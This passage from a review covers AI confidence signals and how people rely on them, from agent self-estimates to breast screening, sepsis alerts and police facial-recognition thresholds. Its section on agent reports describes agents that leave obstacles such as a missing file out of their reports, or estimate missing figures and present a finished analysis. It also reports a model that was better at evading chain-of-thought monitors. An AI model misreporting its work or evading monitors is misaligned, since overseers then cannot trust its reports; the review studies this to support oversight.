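The effect of a fixed confidence threshold for stopping an agent would therefore depend heavily on when the operator applied it. Claude's average estimate was above 50% at the first checkpoint and far below it at the last, though the agent's real success rate was 27% throughout. Stopping when confidence drops sharply would be worse, because Claude's confidence dropped slightly more on tasks that succeeded (46 points) than on those that failed (38 points). Gemini was the exception, as its estimates became more informative after the first quarter of the task.

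*Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* argues that methods designed for single answers, including temperature scaling, semantic entropy and stated confidence, work poorly on agent tasks. Its probes work without questioning the agent, but they require access to the model's internals.

### Reports that leave out obstacles

An operator who reads only an agent's final report also depends on what the agent includes in it. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reported that, in two tests, the two new models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than the previous model did. On most of OpenAI's alignment tests, they scored about the same as the previous model. Instructions that OpenAI added to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions.

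When an agent leaves an error out of its report, several trust signals can fail at once. For example, if an agent can't find a sales file, estimates the missing figures and reports a finished analysis, a second model that sees only the report has no evidence that the figures were estimated. Repeated runs may also agree because the file is missing every time. A record of the agent's actions would still contain the failed attempt to open the file, so a simple rule could flag any task with an unreported error.

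Some monitors also read the model's written reasoning, known as its chain of thought. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the models' safety documentation, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that OpenAI found GPT-6.2 Astra better than its predecessor at evading such monitors in some tests. Mowshowitz expects this kind of monitoring to lose most of its value where it matters most, but thinks monitors that see both the reasoning and the actions can still catch some sabotage attempts for now. Operators therefore have reason to give more weight to records of what an agent did than to its written reasoning.

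### What a customer can compute

Many organisations can access a language model only through a vendor's interface, where they send and receive text. They can still use most of the signals above.

| Signal | What it needs | Can a customer compute it from text alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | An extra instruction in the prompt | Yes |
| Agreement or semantic entropy | Several answers, and for semantic entropy a model to compare meanings | Yes, at about five times the cost for five answers |
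| Document support | The retrieved passages and a model to check each claim | Yes, if the customer can see the passages |
| Review by a second agent | The task, the result and the relevant files | Yes |
| Search limits and failed actions | A record of the agent's actions | Only if the customer runs the tools or the vendor supplies the record |
| Token probability | Probabilities for the tokens in the answer | Only if the vendor returns them |
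| Activation classifier | Internal activations and labelled outcomes | No, unless the customer runs an open-weight model |

The signals a customer can compute cost money. In Kaddour and colleagues' study, an ordinary review by a second agent cost $0.23 per patch and a search for bugs cost $0.52. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the bug search ranked the patches no better than the ordinary review.

Even if a customer has access to a signal, their threshold for it may no longer fit after the vendor replaces the model behind the interface. The poor result for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite shows that a newer model can give worse confidence figures than an older one. To guard against this, a customer can keep a set of questions with known answers, test each new version on them, and reset the threshold before relying on it again.

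## Experiments with people who are shown the signals

A signal that ranks errors well can still fail to improve decisions. People may ignore it, follow it blindly, or have no better answer when it warns of a mistake. Researchers test this by showing some participants only an AI's answer and others the answer with a signal, then comparing how well the two groups decide.

### Appropriate reliance and reported trust

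People rely on an AI appropriately when they accept its right answers and reject its wrong ones. Accepting a wrong answer is over-reliance, and rejecting a right one is under-reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that measured this behaviour. It discusses automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's answer over one's own judgement, as one cause of over-reliance.

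Accuracy alone doesn't show whether people rely on an AI appropriately. If an AI answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 75 right, someone who accepts every answer scores 75. Someone who accepts 65 of the right answers and rejects 10 of the wrong ones also scores 75, but has at least tried to tell right answers from wrong ones. When there are more than two possible answers, a person who rejects a wrong one still has to find the right one.

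The trust people report in a questionnaire may not match how they use a system. A person may trust a system but rarely use it, or use one they distrust because they have no alternative. In several of the experiments below, ratings and behaviour diverged, so a supplier's survey showing that operators trust a confidence display is weak evidence that the display helps them.

### Confidence scores on census records

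In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked 72 online workers to predict whether people in the 1994 US census earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants made their own prediction, then chose between it and the AI's prediction. Half saw the AI's confidence scores, which were well calibrated and worded as the number of times out of 10 that the AI was correct on similar people.

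Participants who saw the AI's confidence chose its prediction much more often when that confidence was above 80%. Those who didn't see it relied on the AI about equally at every confidence level. The display adjusted trust as intended but did not significantly improve the accuracy of the final decisions.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that people and the AI struggled with the same cases. Participants alone were right 65% of the time and the AI 75%, and the AI did better at every confidence level, including the lowest. A low-confidence warning therefore helped little, because the person's own answer was usually less likely to be right than the AI's.

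Suppose an AI is right on 54 of 60 confident answers and 22 of 40 doubtful ones, for a total of 76. If a person takes over the doubtful cases and gets half of them right, the total falls to 74, but with the same signal it rises to 82 if the person gets 70% of them right.

Some participants knew one fact that the AI lacked, the marital status of the person the prediction was about. This gave them little advantage, because removing marital status from the model lowered its accuracy only from 84% to 83%. Nine other participants saw no confidence score, but were shown how each attribute had influenced the AI's prediction. This information neither adjusted their trust nor improved their accuracy, though nine people are too few for a firm conclusion.

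Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues (2023), in *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making*, did find a gain. They randomly assigned 445 participants to get no AI help, the AI's prediction, or the prediction with its uncertainty. One of the three tasks used the same census data, and the others were to judge credit risk and to predict whether a student would pass.

People were most accurate when they saw both the prediction and its uncertainty, but most of the gain came from the prediction. The published test statistics imply that the prediction raised accuracy by about 1.15 standard deviations and that the uncertainty display added another 0.27. The gain from the uncertainty display was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049).

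The two experiments conflict less than they seem to. Zhang and colleagues showed confidence scores to 36 people and not to another 36. An experiment of that size would detect a gain of 0.27 standard deviations only about one time in five, so their result doesn't rule out a small benefit.

Marusich and colleagues estimated uncertainty by making 100 slightly altered copies of each case and measuring how much the model's probabilities varied. Before showing the estimates to anyone, they checked their quality against the true answers, which an operator would not have. They say that the method would be "reckless and naive" without those answers. Their result shows what good uncertainty information can do, but an unchecked runtime signal may not have the same effect.

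Even with this help, only 7 of 148 participants were more accurate than the AI predictions they received, compared with 2 of the 150 who saw only the predictions.

### Does the format matter?

In a second experiment, Marusich and colleagues compared four displays of uncertainty with 600 participants. Some displays gave a single probability and others a range of probabilities, drawn either as a needle on a scale or as a pattern of dots. They found no significant difference in accuracy, although they had expected the ranges to work better and the dots to show them best. For yes-or-no tasks like these, an operator would probably gain little from a more elaborate chart.

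Conformal prediction sets change what the person sees more radically, by listing several possible answers when the model is uncertain.

Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, gave 450 participants either no help, a list of the model's three most likely answers, or a conformal set. The list and the set had about the same chance of containing the true answer. The tasks were to name an object photographed from an awkward angle and shown for 0.22 seconds, identify the emotion in an online comment, and classify a name in a sentence.

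| Task | Average size of conformal set | Gain over no help | Gain over fixed list of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 1.68 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Emotions | 2.49 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Names | 1.82 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

The gains are measured in standard deviations of participants' accuracy, and all are statistically significant. Conformal sets helped most when they contained a single answer. They had no consistent effect on speed, because reading a list takes time even if it narrows the choice.

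On emotions, participants were right 59.1% of the time with conformal sets and 55.4% with fixed lists, while the model's top answer was right 67.2% of the time. The model also beat assisted participants on names, but on objects even unassisted people beat the model. Assisted participants may have done worse than the model on emotions and names partly because the display didn't show which answer the model ranked highest. The experiment also had no group that saw only the model's top answer.

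*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang and Kamali, 2024) reports a large online experiment that compared showing people conformal prediction sets with showing them the model's first choice or a list of its top choices. On easy images, people's accuracy with conformal sets was equal to or lower than with the other two displays. The sets gave some advantage on images unlike the model's training data, especially when the sets were small.

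The two results are compatible. A fixed list of three is easy to improve on because it makes people choose even when the model is nearly certain, whereas a single answer is harder to improve on in easy cases because it is usually right. Prediction sets therefore look most useful when the model's first choice is often wrong but a short list still contains the right answer. However, their guarantee weakens when inputs differ from the calibration data.

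### Overall accuracy and probabilities for each answer

Some systems show operators only the AI's overall accuracy. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested this approach with 27 people who solved visual puzzles by choosing the missing panel in a pattern. The interface showed the AI's past accuracy as about 76%.

Participants were right 37.0% of the time alone and 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer. If the AI performed as stated, participants who copied every answer would have scored about 76%. Adding an explanation of the answer did not improve accuracy, which was 48.8%, but it raised participants' confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale. Participants who were more confident at the start were less likely to switch to the AI's answer when it conflicted with their own.

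The 49.8% figure comes from an experiment that gave people an overall accuracy rating but no confidence score for individual answers, so it is not evidence about uncertainty signals. Cohen and colleagues tested such scores in two further experiments with 20 people in each group. They chose the questions so that the AI was right on six out of ten. One experiment used visual puzzles and the other used logic questions from the US law school admission test.

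| Task and display | Right AI answers accepted | Wrong AI answers corrected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, answer and probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| Puzzles, answer and AI-written explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | About 57% |
| Logic, answer alone | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Logic, answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Logic, answer and AI-written explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

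On the puzzles, no display was significantly better than the answer alone, although participants rated probabilities highest for clarity, understanding and trust. On the logic questions, probabilities again did not help, but explanations greatly improved accuracy. Readers can check a written argument for gaps, but a probability does not show them where to look. A description of a visual pattern in words may be harder to check against the picture.

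Cohen and colleagues also calculated how accurate the puzzle answers would have been if software had accepted the AI's answer whenever its top probability was far enough above the next one, and kept the participant's answer otherwise. Accuracy would have been 69.5% instead of 60.5%. This figure may be optimistic because they calculated it after the experiment from the same responses. Still, it suggests that participants didn't use all the information in the probabilities, and that a fixed deferral rule may sometimes use a signal better than a person does.

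### What people do with a percentage

Calibration makes a displayed percentage accurate, but people may not treat it as accurate when they act. Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, 2025) tested this with 150 online workers who decided whether to cancel an outdoor activity after a rain forecast, and 175 who decided whether to approve loans. Calibration reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 8.9% to 0.8% for rain and from 6.4% to 0.6% for loans. Calibration barely changed how closely participants' decisions followed the predictions.

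They then applied a correction from prospect theory, an account of how people weigh risks. It holds that people treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller. The perceived value of a probability p is:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

With their value of 0.71 for γ, people treat a displayed 90% as about 79% and a displayed 10% as about 17%. A system therefore has to display about 90% to convey a true probability of 79%.

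In both tasks, people's decisions followed the predictions more closely with this correction added to calibration than with calibration alone. Reported trust didn't differ significantly between the displays, apart from one with random outcomes. The experiment measured how closely actions correlated with predictions, not whether people made better decisions. Following a poor prediction more closely would do harm. The correction also deliberately makes the displayed figures overconfident at the high end, so an auditor would need the original figures to check calibration.

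People can also learn to correct a biased signal themselves. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) had 200 participants judge whether an AI had correctly named the most common colour in a cloud of moving dots. The colours were equally common, so the AI's confidence was the only useful information. The AI was right half the time, and participants learned after each of their 50 judgements whether they had judged it correctly.

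| AI's confidence | Accuracy in first 10 judgements | Accuracy in last 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed, with high confidence for wrong answers | 42% | 69% |

A participant who used the signal perfectly would have reached 97% accuracy. When confidence was too high, participants accepted 62% of the AI's wrong answers at first but only 19% by the end. The reversed signal was much harder to learn. In that group, 44% of participants were still at or below 60% accuracy in the last 20 judgements, compared with fewer than 15% in the other groups.

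Li and Steyvers model this learning with two numbers, where c is the AI's stated confidence and v is the chance of being right that the person assigns to it:

log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w · log(c / (1 − c))

Here b is general trust in the AI and w is sensitivity to its confidence. With two possible answers, temperature scaling is the same adjustment with b = 0 and w = 1/T. Participants began with an estimated b of 0.60, so they expected an AI reporting 50% confidence to be right about 65% of the time. After each judgement, b and w change in proportion to the gap between what the person expected and what happened.

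Operators can therefore adapt to a consistent bias if feedback is frequent, but they may have to adapt again if a supplier recalibrates the component or replaces the model.

### Hedges on right and wrong answers

Language models can express uncertainty in words, with phrases such as "I'm not sure". Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, studied such hedges in a puzzle where a person who can't see the board describes a piece and an AI places it. They showed 210 participants recordings of these exchanges and asked whether they would accept each placement. The AI chose the right piece 36% of the time.

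The last column of the table, calculated from the published rates, gives the share of placements that participants either accepted correctly or declined correctly.

| What participants saw | Accepted right placements | Accepted wrong placements | Appropriate decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's original message | 79% | 78% | 43% |
| Message and a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% | 56% |
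| Description, with hedges only on wrong placements | 74% | 36% | 67% |
| Description, with hedges based on the model's uncertainty | 60% | 50% | 54% |
| Original message and a view of the board | 65% | 30% | 68% |

With the original message alone, participants couldn't tell right placements from wrong ones. Adding a precise description helped, even without a measure of uncertainty, because participants could compare the description with what they had asked for.

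Hedges helped further when the researchers used the true answers to add them only to wrong placements, covering about half of those. When the model's own uncertainty determined where hedges appeared, acceptance of the hedged placements fell from 57% to 41% for wrong ones and from 87% to 49% for right ones. The differences from the description alone were not statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't prove that these hedges did harm, but it gives no sign that they helped.

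Both kinds of hedge used the same wording, so the problem was the signal. On the placements used in the experiment, the model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.5, no better than chance. Of the placements flagged as uncertain, 69% were wrong, compared with 64% of all placements. People treated the hedge as a warning, but it contained almost no information about where the errors were.

### What the person knows that the model doesn't

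Most of these participants had no special knowledge of the task. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) instead studied 23 experienced trivia players in 24 competitive matches with 16 AI agents. On some questions, each team first agreed on an answer, then saw two AI teammates' answers, confidence scores and explanations before giving a final answer.

The questions were meant to use the different strengths of people and AI. Teams working with AI did better than either alone, and in 5.5% of cases they reached a correct answer that neither had at first. This supports Zhang and colleagues' explanation of their own result, that people add most when they know things the model doesn't.

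The confidence scores contributed little to the gain. When a team and an AI disagreed, using the AI's confidence to decide between them was barely better than chance. A signal can most easily change a decision when the two disagree, so a score with a good AUROC across all answers may still be useless when the operator needs it.

Agreement from an AI teammate could also mislead teams. When a team's first answer was wrong and one AI teammate repeated the mistake, the team failed to adopt the correct suggestion 64.5% of the time. Gor and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence that supports existing beliefs. Explanations that cited specific clues in the question made teams 12% more likely to abandon a wrong answer.

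Teams could also mute an AI teammate to stop it from answering another kind of question on its own. The AI's recent accuracy influenced this choice most. Eight of the nine teams gained points by muting, and the teams captured 79% of the points they could have gained with perfect foresight. They usually muted the AI only after it had lost them points. A visible record of a component's results may be more useful than its confidence in each answer for deciding whether to use it at all.

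### Alignment between two kinds of confidence

Even a calibrated signal can conflict with what the person knows. In *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026) study how the AI's confidence should relate to the person's. The two are aligned if the chance of an outcome never falls when the person's or the AI's confidence in it rises.

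Suppose an inspector is either suspicious of a weld or not, and a component gives it a 40% or 60% chance of being defective. All four combinations are equally common, and the true chances of a defect are:

| | Component says 40% | Component says 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector not suspicious | 10% | 70% |
| Inspector suspicious | 70% | 50% |

The component is calibrated, since the columns average 40% and 60%. But when the inspector is suspicious, a higher figure from the component means a lower chance of a defect. This could happen if the inspector has noticed something the camera can't see when the figure is low, but both are reacting to a stain that is often harmless when it is high.

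If repair is worthwhile only when the chance of a defect is above 60%, a suspicious inspector should repair welds rated 40% and pass those rated 60%. Anyone who sensibly treats a higher rating as a stronger warning will get at least one of these decisions wrong. In earlier work, Corvelo Benz and Gomez-Rodriguez proved that calibration alone cannot rule this out.

Alignment also makes the signal easier to learn. With three levels of personal confidence and 11 levels of AI confidence, a person might otherwise have to learn the best decision for each of 33 combinations. Under alignment, the person has to learn only three AI-confidence thresholds, one for each level of personal confidence.

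Corvelo Benz and colleagues express this as regret, the total benefit lost while learning compared with always making the best decision. For |H| levels of human confidence, |B| levels of AI confidence and T decisions, any learner's worst-case regret grows at least as fast as √(|H|·|B|·T). When alignment is perfect, their learning method's regret grows no faster than √(|H|·T·log T), a bound that does not depend on the number of AI confidence levels.

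On data from two experiments with people, the method still learned faster than one that didn't assume alignment, as long as a weaker form of alignment held. These tests simulated an algorithm, so they don't show that people learn in the same way. The theory also assumes that the person finds out the true outcome after every decision, but an operator often doesn't.

### Why the results differ

The table sets the main results on confidence and prediction sets side by side.

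| Experiment | Participants and task | Stakes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Online workers, income | 5 cents gained or 2 lost per decision | Confidence adjusted reliance but not accuracy |
| Marusich and colleagues | Online workers, income, credit and grades | Fixed payment | Uncertainty slightly improved accuracy |
| Cresswell and colleagues | Online workers, objects, emotions and names | Payment partly based on accuracy | Conformal sets beat fixed lists |
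| Gor and colleagues | Experienced players, trivia | Tournament points | Teams gained from AI, but confidence was a poor guide in disagreements |

Participants in all four experiments received feedback on their answers, so the presence of feedback can't explain the differences in results. Payment doesn't explain them either, since the experiment with fixed payment found a gain and the one that paid for each decision did not. The quality of the signal and the choice of comparison explain more. Marusich and colleagues had checked their uncertainty estimates against the true answers, while the trivia players saw scores from 16 agents whose calibration varied. The prediction sets were compared with a list of three answers that gave no indication of uncertainty.

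Expertise matters mainly when it adds knowledge the model lacks. The trivia players could contribute facts that their AI teammates didn't have, while the census participants had almost the same information as the model. An experienced weld inspector who can touch the part or look at it from another angle is closer to the trivia players, but one who sees only the same photograph as the model may be closer to the census participants.

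### Short sessions and long shifts

Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 experiments they reviewed used novices and that seven used a simulated AI. The median participant took only 9 minutes to complete the experiment on learning biased confidence and 24 minutes to judge the puzzle recordings, so neither experiment shows how people treat a warning late in a shift or after months of false alarms.

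The AIs in these experiments also make errors far more often than most useful components do. The participants who learned to correct biased confidence saw the AI make about 25 mistakes in 50 judgements. If a component is wrong 5% of the time, an operator would have to learn the outcomes of about 500 decisions to see as many mistakes.

The best display can also depend on how rare errors are. In the puzzle experiment, people made appropriate decisions about as often with hedges based on the model's uncertainty (54%) as without them (56%). If the AI had been right 95% of the time and people had accepted right and wrong placements at the same rates as in the experiment, the hedges would have lowered the share of appropriate decisions from 77% to 60%, because nearly every placement they discouraged people from accepting would have been right.

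Practice may offset some of these problems. Over the trivia matches, the teams' rate of inaccurate decisions on the collaborative questions fell from 28% to 18%. But those players saw the score after every question, while an operator who passes a cracked weld may never learn of the mistake.

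## What deployed systems and their operators show

Most of the experiments in the last section took minutes and had low stakes. Hospitals and police forces use similar signals for decisions with real consequences, but they rarely find out whether the decisions were correct in cases the signal doesn't flag. They also usually change several other things at the same time, which makes the signal's effect hard to isolate. Breast screening comes closest to a clean test, because later diagnoses reveal many of the missed cancers.

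### Breast screening with two thresholds

In the Dutch national screening programme, two radiologists read every mammogram. *AI Should Read Mammograms Only When Confident* (Verboom, Kroes and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI could replace both radiologists on the exams where it was most certain. The system finds suspicious regions, estimates how likely each is to be malignant, and combines the results into a score from 1 to 100 for the whole exam. It also computes an uncertainty, and if this is above one threshold, two radiologists read the exam regardless of the score. Otherwise, the system recalls the woman for further tests if the score is above a second threshold.

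The study tested eight measures of uncertainty, some of them based on Monte Carlo dropout. The best one averaged the malignancy estimates for the most suspicious region and took the entropy of that average. This entropy is highest when the average is 50%, so the AI acted alone when the region looked clearly harmless or clearly malignant. Simple measures did at least as well as those that needed more computation, which fits the benchmark results on softmax scores.

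Verboom and colleagues used 41,471 exams from 2003 to 2018, setting the thresholds on half and testing the arrangement on the other half.

| Who reads | Exams read by radiologists | Cancers found per 1,000 exams | Recalls per 1,000 exams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 100% | 6.7 | 23.9 |
| AI alone when certain, radiologists otherwise | 61.9% | 6.6 | 23.7 |
| AI dismisses the lowest scores, radiologists read the rest | 91.1% | Similar | Similar |
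| AI alone | 0% | Similar | 52.8 |

The AI would have decided 381 of every 1,000 exams without a radiologist. The published rates imply that it would have recalled about five of these women and cleared the other 376.

The uncertainty signal identified the exams on which the AI was reliable. The AI's malignancy score separated cancers from healthy exams with an AUROC of 0.96 when the AI was certain and 0.87 when it was not. In the certain group, the AI found 85.4% of cancers, which was not significantly different from the radiologists' 88.9%. But that group contained only about 77 cancers in the test half of the data, so the gap is about three cancers, and the significance test could easily have missed a real shortfall of several percentage points.

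The comparison with the third row of the table doesn't fully isolate the signal's effect, because that arrangement lets the AI dismiss exams but not recall anyone. Cancers it wrongly dismisses therefore can't be offset by cancers it finds that radiologists miss.

If all the published rates count the same cancers, radiologists found a little under two-thirds of the cancers in the exams that the AI deferred. The deferred exams were therefore hard for people too, as in the census experiment. Here, though, the radiologists read them better than the AI did, so deferral was worthwhile.

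This study was retrospective, so no woman's care depended on the AI. Unlike most field studies, it let researchers look up what happened to women who were sent home. The dataset included 332 cancers found at screening and 34 that appeared between screening rounds, according to AuntMinnie's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*. The follow-up revealed less about women whom only the AI would have recalled. They never had the extra tests, so an AI recall for an early cancer would count as a false alarm unless someone found the cancer within two years.

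The design also can't show how radiologists would behave if they saw only the exams that the AI found difficult. Nobody measured reading time, and reading 38% fewer exams may save much less than 38% of the work if the remaining ones take longer. All the exams came from one screening unit and one manufacturer's equipment, so the thresholds might not suit other units or equipment. Verboom told AJMC (2025) that the numbers probably wouldn't carry over directly to countries such as the United States, where usually only one radiologist reads each exam. In a press release from RSNA, which publishes the journal, one of the researchers said "We're not there yet" after imagining a future in which some women could be sent home without a radiologist seeing their mammograms.

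A Swedish randomised trial by Lång and colleagues, summarised in *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence*, gives stronger evidence that AI can help in practice. Among 80,033 women, AI-supported screening found 6.1 cancers per 1,000, compared with 5.1 for standard double reading, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.052). It also reduced the reading workload by 44.3%. But the trial compared two complete screening procedures, so its result doesn't show that an uncertainty signal was responsible.

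### A sepsis model that can abstain

*Integrating artificial intelligence into healthcare systems* notes that few medical AI models get past retrospective tests. One exception is COMPOSER, which predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021) developed it with data from 515,720 patients and described it in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"*. COMPOSER uses conformal prediction to compare each patient with the training data. If the patient's data are too unfamiliar, perhaps because of a typing error or an unusual illness, it marks the case "indeterminate" instead of giving a risk score.

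*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) examines a model used in two emergency departments in San Diego. From December 2022, the system calculated a sepsis risk score for each patient every hour. When a nurse opened the chart of a patient whose score was above the threshold, an alert showed the main reasons for the score. The nurse could reply that there was no suspected infection, that treatment was already under way, or that they would notify a doctor immediately.

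The researchers compared 1,152 septic patients from the first five months after the launch with 5,065 from the previous two years. In those five months, 9.5% of septic patients died in hospital, against an expected 11.4%. They estimate that 22 more patients survived. Staff also completed the recommended set of early treatments for 53.4% of patients, against an expected 48.4%.

More than half of the estimated fall in mortality comes from a statistical model's forecast that mortality would otherwise have risen. Observed mortality fell by only 0.8 percentage points, from 10.3% before the launch, and the forecast rise accounts for the other 1.1 points. A rise is plausible because the alerts started in winter, when sepsis outcomes tend to be worse, but the study had no group of similar patients treated without alerts at the same time. Mortality fell significantly at one hospital but not at the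 other.

The alert may also have changed which patients counted as septic. To count, a patient needed signs of organ damage, a blood culture and at least four days of intravenous antibiotics, and an alert can prompt doctors to order the culture and the antibiotics. If it did so for milder cases, the death rate among septic patients would fall even if the alert saved no lives. The daily number of septic patients rose by about 11% after the launch, although winter may explain that. Patients' age, other illnesses and organ-damage scores were similar before and after the launch, which is evidence against an influx of milder cases but doesn't rule it out.

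Even if the whole improvement is real, the study doesn't show that abstention caused it. The hospitals introduced the model, the alerts, staff training, regular feedback and a chat link to doctors together. The main results don't include how often COMPOSER abstained or what happened to those patients. A direct test would run the same model with abstention on for some patients and off for others. An easier check would be to record the scores COMPOSER would have given to indeterminate cases, hide them from staff, and compare them with later diagnoses. This check is feasible, because the team had already run the system silently before the launch while doctors reviewed its outputs.

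The nurses may also have been unable to tell when the system abstained. The alert appears only when a score exceeds the threshold, so a nurse would presumably see no alert for either a low-risk patient or an indeterminate one. The indeterminate patient may need a closer look, and a nurse who takes the absence of an alert as reassurance could miss that.

### Alarm fatigue

Abstention was meant to reduce false alarms, which can lead staff to stop responding to alerts. Earlier work had found that, at the threshold the hospitals chose, COMPOSER detected 80% of sepsis cases and about one alert in five was correct. Although most alerts were false, nurses ignored only 5.9% of them by closing the chart without replying. They said they would notify a doctor for over half of the alerts, and their responses stayed much the same for five months.

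The low number of alerts probably helped. The departments produced 235 a month, or 1.65 per nurse. Earlier tests had suggested that abstention cut false alarms by 75%. If that figure and the one-in-five accuracy both held in use, nurses would have received about 800 alerts a month without abstention, or between five and six each. They might have tolerated that too, but the study doesn't show how many alerts it would have taken for them to stop responding.

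When nurses responded to an alert by saying they would notify a doctor, patients received antibiotics about 20 hours sooner than when nurses closed the chart without replying, after adjustment for age, illness and other factors. But nurses may have said this about the patients who already looked sickest, and those patients would probably have received antibiotics sooner anyway, so a reply doesn't prove that the alert changed a patient's care.

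Boussina and colleagues contrast COMPOSER with a widely used sepsis score from Epic, a supplier of electronic health records. Researchers at the University of Michigan found that the Epic score performed substantially worse at their hospital than Epic had reported and produced an unacceptable number of false alarms. A hospital that buys such a score can't assume the supplier's threshold will give its staff a tolerable number of alerts.

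### A police threshold that went up and came down

British police use software that scores facial similarity to help identify people in photographs and video stills. It compares each face with about 19 million photographs taken in custody and returns the most similar faces that score above a set threshold. Police run around 25,000 searches a month, according to *Summary* (2025), the Home Office's account of a test of the software.

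For the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), testers searched for 401 volunteers among about 180,000 photographs. The database included the volunteer's photograph in some searches and omitted it in others, where any match was therefore wrong. The table shows how often the software returned the right person when the photograph was included and a wrong person when it was omitted.

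| Threshold | Right person returned | Wrong person returned, all searches | Searches for White women | Searches for Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.1% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 3.2% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 14.9% | 71.6% |

A similarity score of 0.80 means different things for different demographic groups. At that threshold, a search for a Black woman who wasn't in the database was about 100 times as likely to return someone as the same search for a White woman. These false matches harm the people returned, who are usually from the same demographic group as the person police are looking for.

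Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned in September 2024 that their facial recognition software was biased against women, Black people and people aged 40 or under. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. It reversed the decision a month later, after forces complained that they were getting fewer investigative leads. The share of searches that returned a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%. Internal documents described the searches as "a once effective tactic" that now produced results "of limited benefit".

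The forces judged the threshold by how many leads it produced, but a lead may point to the wrong person. If police photographs had scored like those in the laboratory test, and the higher threshold was 0.85 or 0.90, almost all the matches at that threshold would have been correct. The right person would then have been in the database for about 15% of searches. Of the 56 searches per 100 that returned someone at the lower threshold, about 41 would have returned only wrong people.

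Police images are often worse than the laboratory's, however. A blurred still can lower the score of a correct match, so the higher threshold may also have removed many useful leads. The published figures don't show whether it did, because they count searches that returned results, not correct identifications. To find out, police would have to follow up a sample of matches from both thresholds.

The higher threshold also reduced correct matches more for some groups than for others. At 0.90, the software returned the right person for 97.9% of Asian subjects, 91.3% of White subjects and 86.9% of Black subjects, while at 0.80 the figures were all about 99%. Raising the threshold removed the difference in false matches but created one in correct matches. Essex Police's *LFR understanding the results* (2026), a public explanation of live face matching, describes a similar trade-off. No single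 threshold gave every group the same results on both measures, and a better algorithm may be the only way to avoid this trade-off. The Home Office has bought one that it says can run without significant differences between groups.

The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold forces now use, but the Home Office's *Summary* states that the operational setting finds a person who is in the database in over 99% of searches. In the laboratory results, only thresholds of about 0.80 or below reached that rate, and at 0.80 nearly a tenth of searches for Black women who were not in the database wrongly returned a match. The rate of false matches in police use could be higher, because the national database holds about 100 times as many faces as the test did.

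The ICO, the data protection regulator, didn't know about the bias either. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the deputy commissioner called it "disappointing" that nobody had told the office, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police.

Some forces have been more cautious with live face matching, which compares passers-by with a watchlist. South Wales Police lets staff lower the threshold only "with a full rationale", according to Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition*. Essex Police paused live matching after identifying possible accuracy and bias risks, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026). Operators can therefore respond to evidence of error as well as to a shortage of leads.

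### What the alerts leave out

Figures for live matching look much better. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, reports that 2,067 of the Metropolitan Police's 2,077 alerts in 2024–25 were correct at a threshold of 0.6. The ten false alerts were 0.5% of all alerts, or 0.0003% of faces scanned. The first percentage is more useful to an officer deciding whether to stop someone.

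Neither figure shows how many people on the watchlist walked past without triggering an alert. An officer soon finds out whether an alert was wrong, but nobody checks the millions of faces that score below the threshold. A force could raise the threshold until every alert was correct and still miss most of the people it was looking for.

Definitions of success differ as well. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* found 81 positive matches in 4,006 searches, or 2%, and concluded that the technology was of limited use to Police Scotland. This is so far below the 56% in the police chiefs' documents that the two figures probably measure different things. A "match" could mean a list of similar faces or a result that helped an investigation.

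### What investigators understood

The Home Office's main safeguard against false matches is human review. A trained user compares the photographs, an investigating officer checks the result, and both are supposed to look for other evidence before acting. The Home Office says in its *Summary* that it is confident this review protects the public from the software's bias.

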